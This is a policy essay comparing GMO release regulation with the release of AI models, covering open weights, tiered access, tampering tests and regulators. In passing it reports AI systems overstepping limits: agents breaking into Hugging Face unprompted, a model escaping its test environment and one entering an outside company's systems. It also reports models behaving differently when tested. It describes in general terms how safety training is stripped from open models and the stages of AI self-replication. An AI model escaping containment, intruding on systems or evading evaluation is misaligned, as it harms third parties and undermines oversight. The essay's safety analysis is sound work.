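A service would have to meet all the conditions of its grade. If the developer could not stop a running task on an interface, that interface could offer only the general permissions, even if the developer knew its customers well. For Astra, this rule would have restricted agents on the interfaces where OpenAI's monitor cannot pause them.

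*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators run the tiers, which would keep commercial pressure out of the decisions. But a regulator that had to approve every update would also delay fixes. Copying the contained-use rules would be more practical. Developers could start services in the two lower grades once they had notified the regulator, but would need written consent for the vetted grade and for the first public launch of any model with abilities as dangerous as Astra's. The regulator could also set a minimum period between stages and require the developer to say in advance which results would stop the next stage from going ahead.

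One drawback of vetting, reflected in Solaiman's trade-off, is that it tends to favour large companies and government agencies, even though volunteers maintain some of the software that most needs protecting. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public bodies and essential services with limited resources, which would help some of those left out. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help others.

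The ability to withdraw a model should count for less when a single answer could do serious damage. Switching off an agent stops it from sending too many emails, but a user who has learned how to produce a pathogen keeps that knowledge after the model is withdrawn. The developer needs to block requests for such information before the model answers, and if it can't do so reliably, the model should not be in the general grade.

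## Is publishing model weights like releasing an organism?

Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI developers come to deliberate release, because they cannot get the copies back. That is a good reason to borrow the GMO rule that assessment must come before release. But publication has benefits that hosted access cannot match, and the harm it adds depends on what other developers have already published.

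### Copies that nobody can recall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, treats the release of weights as irreversible. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users from finding it, but people who have saved a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. Scotts' bentgrass similarly kept growing after growers had cleared the trial fields.

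Corrections are hard to distribute too. Unlike the developer of a hosted model, the developer of an open one can only publish a new version and hope people switch to it. Any business that has built a product on the old version inherits its faults.

Other people can also change an open model. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out a hosted service's filters and train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect. Concordia AI, which specialises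 in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, produced the framework together.

Few people need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, since once one team has done it and uploaded the result, anyone can download it. Tse and colleagues warn against assessing each type of user separately, from the ordinary user to the well-funded attacker, because the most skilled users can supply modified models to the rest.

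Testing the original model reveals little about the versions that other people derive from it. A seed company must assess a cross between two modified varieties, but anyone can merge two open models without telling anybody. Licences don't help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbids.

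All this shifts the burden to the period before publication, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues. A release assessment for a model could follow the same six steps as one for a crop, from identifying hazards to an overall conclusion. But it would also have to cover how others could modify the model after release.

### Testing the altered model

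In August 2025, before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, the company's researchers deliberately made the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model heavily but could not have built it from scratch.

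The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. Finally, they compared the results with open models from other developers and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "high" risk in its own framework.

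The biology version improved considerably, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use the browser. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking version hardly improved. It failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights might slightly increase the biological risk from open models but would not advance the frontier, and it published them.

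The method is a sound answer to irreversibility because it measures what an attacker could make from the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such tampering tests among the main research needs for open models. The result is less certain, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. On the other hand, they did not retrain the competing open models in the same way, so those models could be more dangerous than their scores suggest. In that case, gpt-oss would add less risk than it appeared to.

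Later models may not get the same favourable answer. In 2025, OpenAI judged that all the models it had tested were well below its "high" level for hacking. In September 2026, it rated its hosted model GPT-6 Astra "critical". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open model could match Astra's hacking ability by about April 2027, and the same kind of test, applied honestly, would probably show that it should not be published.

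### Taking out knowledge before release

Because people can remove safeguards added after training, some researchers put more hope in controlling what the model learns during training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

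The protection stays with every copy, as it does with a microbe that depends on an added nutrient. But a user can also supply what is missing. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody gives it the documents.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found that this made no substantial difference to the model's biological ability. The two findings are compatible, since halving the text on a subject is far from removing it, but a regulator should ask how thorough the filtering was. Attempts to make a finished model forget what it has learned have done worse, and researchers have defeated leading methods with very little further training.

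### Tools, defences and derived models

A model's weights do not change on their own, but the tools around them improve. Someone who downloads a model today could connect it next year to a better browser, specialist software or a program that lets many copies work together. A release assessment should therefore state which tools the testers used and leave a margin for better ones. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the tools, training or release method changes materially, although a bad result can only serve as a warning if the model is already public.

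The assessment should also cover other people's defences. A model that finds flaws in software does less damage if companies repair them quickly, and one that helps with biology does less if the firms that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold for release by comparing the model's abilities, likely users and likely settings with society's capacity to cope. The same model could then be acceptable in one year but not another or, in principle, in one country but not its neighbour. Since weights cross borders within minutes, though, the assessor would have to consider the least prepared countries as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence of how well such defences work against AI, which is a reason not to count them heavily in a developer's favour.

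After release, the developer would want to know where the model had gone. The nearest equivalents to a GMO's identifier and DNA test are methods for tracing a model's origin. Researchers can infer from a model's weights which earlier model it descends from. A developer can also hide a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, in the weights or in the text the model produces. Other researchers are mapping the models on public websites into a searchable family tree.

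Tse and colleagues concede that people can defeat these methods with some effort, and nobody can trace a copy that stays on a private computer. Tracing would still be useful. If researchers found a serious flaw in a popular model, hosting sites could identify its descendants and warn their users. Investigators could also work out which model an attacker had used. But people with the most to hide are the most likely to remove the mark, so provenance is more useful for finding careless users than malicious ones.

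### What openness is good for

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, far more than a university can spend. Published weights let researchers study models they could not build. Some safety research, including work on how a model represents information internally, requires the weights, which an API does not reveal. Experiments are also easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same.

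Privacy is another benefit. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building and the model works without a reliable internet connection. It can also adapt the model to its own style of medical notes. Others have adapted open models to languages that large companies neglect.

Openness also helps competition. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so rival hosts push the price down towards the cost of computing. No single firm can raise the price, withdraw the model or decide who gets access. Regulators worry that a release cannot be undone, but this also protects small businesses that depend on the model. The security workers who complained that hosted models refused their legitimate requests could run an open model on their own terms.

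Publishing weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims without its permission. Someone is then more likely to find a flaw, but only if people with the right skills look for one, and finding it does not fix the copies already in use. To learn how the developer trained the model, researchers also need the training data and code, which most developers do not publish.

These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge that there are few studies of open AI models. Still, most open models are too weak to be very dangerous. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and requiring written consent for each would do a great deal of harm for little gain in safety. The difficult cases are the few models at or near the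 frontier.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of open weights argue that a regulator should count only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. If criminals can get equally good help elsewhere, banning one more model prevents little crime and deprives honest users of its benefits. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to act if that changed.

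GMO assessors reason in a similar way when they compare a modified crop with its unmodified parent. But the parent variety stays the same, while the baseline for AI rises with every release. Suppose each of ten new models adds 10 per cent to the existing risk. Each increase is small, but together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk too, although their own assessment relied on marginal risk. Applicants under EU law must similarly take account of GMOs already in use.

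The argument is strongest when the alternatives come from abroad. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers who want a model they can download increasingly start with the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek. If the United States alone restricted open weights, many users would choose a Chinese model. That is a serious objection to a national ban, but it does not show that the models are safe. Each company that releases a model can point to the others and be right that its own release adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps growing.

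### Eighteen months or four?

Suppose a developer releases a model as capable as the best closed ones, and on the same day somebody finds a flaw that lets users get dangerous help. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it after one month, but if the weights are public, people can keep using it for 18 months, until it is obsolete. The open release exposes the public to the flaw for 18 times as long.

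Now suppose another developer would have published a comparable open model with the same flaw four months later. People would have had access to the same dangerous help from then on anyway, so only the first four months count against the original release, and the ratio falls from 18:1 to 4:1.

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been that far behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Both may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. The table shows the ratio under each figure.

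| When a comparable open model appears | Basis for the figure | Exposure, open to hosted | Extra months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within 18 months | No substitute | 18:1 | 17 |
| After 3 months | Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 3:1 | 2 |
| After 4 months | Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 | 4:1 | 3 |
| After 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's estimate for cyber ability | 6:1 to 7:1 | 5 to 6 |
| After almost 8 months | The four-month estimate, nearly doubled | Almost 8:1 | Almost 7 |

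The calculation assumes that the harm is the same each month, that equal numbers of people misuse the open and the hosted model, and that someone finds the flaw on the day of release. If nobody found it until three months later, a substitute would be only one month away and the ratio would be 1:1.

The most doubtful assumption concerns the substitute model. Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, not how long it takes another developer to replace a particular open model. The replacement might have better safeguards or lack the dangerous ability. It might also exist only because competitors built on the first model's published weights, in which case the original developer cannot fairly exclude the months after the replacement appears from the effects of the first release. Even a short delay can help defenders, since three extra months might be long enough for software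 companies to repair the flaws that a hacking model would have found.

### Lighter duties for open models

Under GMO law, a company takes on new duties when it moves its oilseed rape from the greenhouse to the field, but under the EU AI Act, releasing a model openly can reduce the developer's duties.

A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market normally has to keep technical documentation for the regulator and give information to businesses that build on the model. Article 53(2) of the Act lifts both duties if the company releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

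The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against attack, whether or not they publish the weights.

Anyone can examine an open model, so paperwork adds less than it would for a closed one, and many open developers are small. The exemption therefore seems fair for weak models. It is harder to see why the law should treat the two methods of release so similarly above the threshold. A developer that has published a model's weights can hardly report misuse it cannot see. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice recognises this problem and encourages developers to focus on safeguards and documentation before release. But no official has to approve the decision to publish, even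 though it is the only decision about the model that the developer cannot reverse.

According to Tse and colleagues, the law treats someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or its systemic risk as the model's provider, with a provider's duties. That may work for a company that regulators can find and that has a reputation to protect, but an anonymous user who removes the safeguards is unlikely to send the AI Office a risk assessment.

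### Proposals for tiered release

Several groups have proposed a middle way between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares four of them.

| Proposal | Who decides | When the weights can become public |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, guided by evaluators, common standards and governments | When there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks |
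| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | Preferably independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes | At once for teaching models; sometimes for research models; never for frontier models |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer | At once in the green zone; after restricted or staged access in the yellow zone; not in the red zone |
| Manhattan Institute | The developer accepts a release schedule, and independent evaluators test each model | On the schedule, once the model has passed |

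All four would test a model before publication. They differ mainly over how much to trust the developer and whether models should normally be published. The Manhattan Institute favours openness most. It would require companies to publish capable models regularly in return for protection from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate on security. The institute admits that the range of models both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

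MAIAM, the strictest proposal, would ban publishing frontier models. This would be odd if "frontier" meant only the newest models, because a dangerous model does not become harmless when a better one appears. MAIAM partly avoids this problem by giving most weight to tests of dangerous abilities. The ban would still give up the benefits of openness for the strongest models, including independent research on how they work, unless researchers could get special access.

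The green, yellow and red zones are more flexible, but the developer judges its own model. Z.AI helped write the framework, which cites the company's own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The example is still useful. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Every stage but the last was reversible. This process is closer to the step-by-step principle than the staged release of GPT-2 was.

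### The exemption from US review

The United States has taken the opposite approach to that of GMO law. After an executive order in June 2026, the Trump administration drew up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the scheme covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reported the exemption for open models. The exact terms remain uncertain because the administration had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

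In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the exemption short-sighted. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a badly configured test. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, which MacCarthy sees as no reason to excuse that model from testing. Ramkumar reported that Meta might not have had to submit its closed models either, which weakens the example. But MacCarthy is right that open models can misbehave as closed ones do. He cites Kimi K3, an open Chinese model that escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

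A review can measure what an open model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to opponents who say a review would be pointless because anyone can remove those safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too, for example through distillation.

Another objection is that no government can ban a file that people have already copied around the world. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and argues that a ban could still reach hosting sites and cloud companies. A ban probably would deter ordinary businesses and casual users. It would do much less to stop a determined attacker with a saved copy, and copying a file is far easier than making a gun. The objection therefore supports reviewing models before publication, when there are no public copies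 to recall.

No US review could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. MacCarthy would make testing a condition of access to the American market and seek an agreement with Beijing on the worst risks. Until such measures are in place, an American developer could fairly complain that a strict review put it at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The reported exemption avoids that problem but gives a company that expects trouble from the reviewers an incentive to avoid them by publishing its weights.

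## Which differences between organisms and AI models weaken the comparison?

Parts of GMO law work only because of how living things behave. An AI model spreads and does harm differently, has no obvious parent to compare it with, and may be out of date within months. These differences undermine some of the law's methods, such as estimating exposure from habitats. They matter much less for the rule that assessment comes before release.

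### Who makes the copies?

A bacterium in soil divides whether or not anyone wants it to. Model weights stay where they are until somebody copies the file, and the copy does nothing until it runs on a computer. The most capable models need expensive, specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. A government can restrict sales of these chips, and a cloud company can refuse to run a particular model, whereas nobody could have cut off the escaped bentgrass from soil and water.

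Vermeer warns that this option may disappear if people can create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the option will probably disappear sooner for published weights than for new models.

Copying by people also has advantages over biological reproduction as a way of spreading. A foreign gene usually slows a bacterium's growth, but a copied file has no such burden, and the thousandth copy works as well as the first. A model's spread depends mainly on whether people want it, and a popular one can reach every continent in a day.

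The comparison with organisms would be closer if models could copy themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of tasks it published in 2025. The tasks cover the stages an agent would have to complete: obtaining money or computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success in its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

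That is a very large rise, but the institute ran the tests in controlled settings, and many of the tasks are simplified versions of a single stage. An agent that can rent a server has not shown that it can steal its own weights. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. Trying again might improve those odds, though real security systems would make each stage harder. The institute had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in the real world. It reached that view before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so regulators should not rely on it for long.

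A runaway copy of an AI model would also have to pay for its computing, so its spread, like that of bacteria, would depend on its growth rate. Suppose a copy costs $3,000 a month to run. If each copy could earn or steal $6,000 a month, it could pay for another copy every month, and there would be more than 4,000 after a year. A copy that brought in only $2,000 a month would stop when its money ran out.

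For now, a regulator can assume that people will do most of the copying. A model that carried out every step of copying by itself would be more like a gene drive, whose safety has to come mostly from keeping it contained.

### Attackers do not behave like pollen

A seed company can estimate how likely its oilseed rape is to produce herbicide-tolerant weeds by measuring how far the pollen travels and finding out where the wild relatives grow. These measurements stay useful because pollen does not adapt to get past barriers, whereas people who want to misuse an AI model look for ways around its safeguards.

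Suppose a safety filter fails on one in 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request. If 1,000 people each try one wording at random, about one will get an answer. But an attacker can keep trying until a wording works and then share it with the other 999. The filter will then fail for nearly all of them until the developer repairs it. A developer that measured only ordinary use would badly underestimate the risk.

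Other harm comes from the system's own choices, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a simulation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the results may not hold after release. Tests on microbes don't have this problem, because a microbe doesn't grow differently when it is being watched.

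GMO assessors have some experience with human behaviour. The oilseed rape company has to consider how farmers will spray the crop, and StarLink maize got into food because businesses failed to keep it separate. But most of those people were careless or had other priorities, and were not trying to hurt anyone. Biosecurity law, which requires security checks on people who want to possess Ebola virus, is a better guide to deliberate misuse than GMO law.

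The first part of a GMO assessment, which sets likelihood aside, still works for AI, because a developer can assume that a malicious person has the model. But to estimate exposure, the developer would have to work out how many people might want to misuse the model and what it would cost them, rather than map habitats. The cost can be very low, as the $200 Llama 2 experiment showed. The number of people who would try is much harder to estimate, and it may rise suddenly after a war starts or somebody publishes instructions.

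### Compared with which parent?

The modified oilseed rape has one intended trait, herbicide tolerance, and a parent variety that farmers already know well. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of intended traits. It can write code, answer medical questions or act as a tutor, and people keep finding other uses for it.

The use can also change without anyone altering the software. Yusoff (2025) gives examples from health care in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, which compares the EU AI Act with Australia's Gene Technology Act. A note-taking tool for doctors looks like office software, but it may invent details and put them in the patient's record. If another doctor relies on the record, the tool has influenced a medical decision. An app that calculates fertility from body temperature can fall into a different risk category depending on whether it is intended for conception or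 contraception. Yusoff objects that the AI Act relies too much on the provider's intended purpose and too little on how people actually use the software.

An assessor also has to decide what to compare a general-purpose model with. The candidates answer different questions.

| Comparator | What the comparison would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | Whether customers would face more risk than they do now | Small increases can add up over many versions |
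| Internet searches and textbooks | How much the model adds to ordinary research | It ignores help that other models already give |
| The best open model | Whether the new model gives attackers anything they lack | The baseline rises with every release |
| One fixed older model | How far the risk has risen since a chosen date | Somebody has to choose the date, and the old model becomes less relevant |

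The closest equivalent to a modified crop's unmodified parent variety is a fixed older model. A regulator could keep a copy and give it the same tests, with the same tools, as each new model. But farmers had grown ordinary oilseed rape for a long time before anyone modified it, and no general-purpose model has a comparable history. A new model no more dangerous than the older one might still be too dangerous, so the regulator would also need fixed limits, such as a ban on publishing any model that can break into well-protected networks without help.

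Comparators in biotechnology are less settled than the oilseed rape example suggests. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* explains that some people saw genome editing in agriculture as a continuation of older breeding methods, while others saw it as a modern biotechnology that raised new questions about whose interests it served. Two assessors could agree about every change to a plant's DNA and still disagree about whether the plant was new. In 2026, the EU settled the question for some edited plants by setting limits on the number and type of DNA changes. That decision was partly political, and choosing a reference model for AI would be too.

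The problem is much smaller for specialised models. If a model only reads chest X-rays, a hospital can compare its mistakes with those of radiologists. The GMO method should work fairly well for such models.

### Slow consents, fast models

In the European Union, approving a field trial can take 90 days, and approving a crop for sale takes at least about seven months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and before the end of the month it had decided not to release the next version.

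Suppose the seven-month procedure applied to a closed model as capable as any in the world. If open models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, one would catch up about three months before officials decided whether to allow abilities that anyone could by then download. A rule that covered every developer would also delay open models, but not those that companies published outside its jurisdiction.

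This is a strong argument against copying the timetable but a weaker one against prior assessment, because much of Europe's delay came from political votes, not from the time scientists needed. The pace of AI releases can also change, as OpenAI's delays to Astra showed.

GMO law also has quicker procedures. A European laboratory that has notified its premises for class 2 work can start another class 2 project on the day it notifies the authority. In Australia, institutional biosafety committees check most of the lower-risk work. Yusoff counts almost 15,000 notifiable low-risk dealings since 2001, about 16 times the 944 applications for the two main types of licence. An AI regulator could likewise reserve full assessments for models with substantially new abilities and let an approved committee check routine updates.

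Approval decisions for open models need to be faster than in GMO law, but monitoring after approval may need to last as long. A consent to sell a genetically modified crop normally lasts up to ten years. That seems far too long for a model that its developer may replace within months, but people can go on using downloaded weights for years after the developer has lost interest. A duty to watch for harm would therefore end too soon if it ended when the next model came out.

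### The case for an Australian-style regulator

Most published comparisons of AI and biotechnology are about who should regulate AI and how cautiously, and pay little attention to the boundary between containment and release. Powles and Yusoff (2024), in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, recommend Australia's Gene Technology Regulator as a model. The regulator's sole aim is to protect people and the environment, while most proposals for AI law also try to promote the industry, a combination Powles and Yusoff call an "impossible compromise". They also object that a plan the Australian government published in September 2024 would let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were high risk.

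Powles and Yusoff argue that AI can be regulated even though it is already widespread, because the methods of molecular biology are widespread too and the regulator still oversees them by sorting the work into categories. This is a fair argument for companies and universities. But Australian gene technology is concentrated in a little over 200 accredited institutions, which a regulator can inspect, whereas anybody with a laptop can use an AI model, and a regulator could never inspect all those users.

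Yusoff's longer article describes how the Australian system separates different kinds of judgment. A scientific committee, which must include a layperson, advises the regulator on licence applications. A second committee considers ethical questions, such as consent and privacy. Ministers supervise the system but take no part in individual risk assessments. The regulator publishes these assessments, which typically run to 40 to 80 pages. This gives the public much better grounds for trusting the result than the EU AI Act does, under which providers largely classify their own systems.

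Yusoff also prefers the point at which Australian law begins to apply. Australia has a "process trigger", so duties start when somebody uses gene technology, long before there is anything to sell. Canada has a "product trigger" and assesses the new traits of the finished organism. Yusoff puts the AI Act in the second group because it applies to systems on their way to market, but this is too simple. Whether the Act covers internal use is disputed, and its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations depends on how a developer made a model, not on what the model can do. Still, a duty that clearly began with training would end the dispute over internal use.

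Yusoff comes closest to the distinction between contained work and release into the environment when explaining that Australia licenses the two separately, but does not consider whether AI models kept inside a company and published models should also have separate licences. Australia now plans to stop dividing its licences that way. Powles and Yusoff mention release only to praise the public consultation that comes before it.

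The Australian system would be hard to run at the scale AI requires. The 944 applications amount to about 40 a year. The government has estimated that about 650 AI companies are headquartered in Australia, so if each applied once a year, the workload would be about 16 times as large. Yusoff proposes regulating by sector and delegating. A hospital, for instance, could have its own AI safety committee, modelled on the biosafety committees, which must have at least one member from outside the institution.

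Such a committee might be good at deciding whether a hospital should use a note-taking tool. It would be less reassuring inside a company that builds frontier models, where members would be judging their employer's main product. Yusoff notes that the regulator has never needed to prosecute a biosafety committee, which may mean that the committees behave well or that enforcement is lenient.

The effect on innovation is uncertain. Powles and Yusoff write that regulating a promising technology until it has a record of safe use does not stop innovation: "In fact, it saves it." A year later, Yusoff accepted that the Australian approach would probably curb innovation in AI, but argued that protection should come first. The article's best evidence for the more hopeful view dates from 2011, when Australia let many clinical trials of modified cell therapies go ahead with only a committee's review.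 Experts say this helped attract trials to the country, but the benefit came from relaxing the rules. A defender could answer that the regulator could relax them safely because it had ten years' experience with strict ones, and AI regulators have nothing similar yet.

Yusoff approves of leaving economic benefits out of risk analysis, as Australia does. The same approach would be awkward for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because helping people repair those flaws also improves safety. A regulator that looked only at how attackers might use the model would miss this benefit.

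### Agreement without barriers

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds genetic engineering the most useful guide if dangerous AI turns out to be cheap to develop. But he notes that biologists nearly always work with physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, which existing laws control. Genetic engineering researchers in the 1970s also broadly agreed that their work carried real risks, even when they disagreed about what to do. AI researchers had reached no such agreement when he wrote in 2024.

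Vermeer recommends genetic engineering as a guide for the case in which AI may have no physical things to control, even though genetic engineering was governable partly because it had them. He borrows its way of setting rules rather than its physical barriers. He wants trusted bodies, such as the US National Academies, to help researchers agree on rules, as happened around the Asilomar conference of 1975. His history of genetic engineering covers that conference and later calls to halt the editing of human embryos, but it does not discuss contained use and deliberate release as legal categories. His conclusions therefore neither support nor undermine using those categories for AI.

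Vermeer uses the history of encryption to warn about the difficulty of controlling files. For about two decades, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strongest ones. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it, and there is some evidence that American firms lost sales to foreign rivals. To comply, companies also built deliberately weak versions into their products, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. He therefore advises governments not to depend heavily on controlling who has software or model weights.

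Model weights resemble encryption software more than they resemble bacteria. But a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Keeping the weights secret should therefore delay the spread of the technology for longer than the export rules delayed the spread of encryption, though the delay would end if somebody stole the file or a rival caught up.

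Agreement among researchers can also fail. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite public warnings and his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it. Vermeer expects a moratorium on AI research to fail for as long as researchers disagree about the risks, and notes that many people who signed a call for a pause in 2023 ignored it. He accepts that an incident that made the danger of catastrophe clear might change this. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious, but not on that scale.

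The essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, although some commentators warn that it could cause planet-wide catastrophes. This description suits modified crops but fits the most capable AI models less well, because the people who know most about those models disagree about whether they are safe.

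Other writers doubt that Asilomar is a good example to follow. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published AI principles named after it. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute repeated problematic features of Asilomar by holding an invitation-only conference, issuing principles and later calling for a temporary pause while experts wrote the rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, which also looks back at the biotechnology of the 1970s, maintains that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust.

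The ice-minus case supports that criticism, because the expert committee approved the field test unanimously and outsiders had to sue to get the environmental effects examined.
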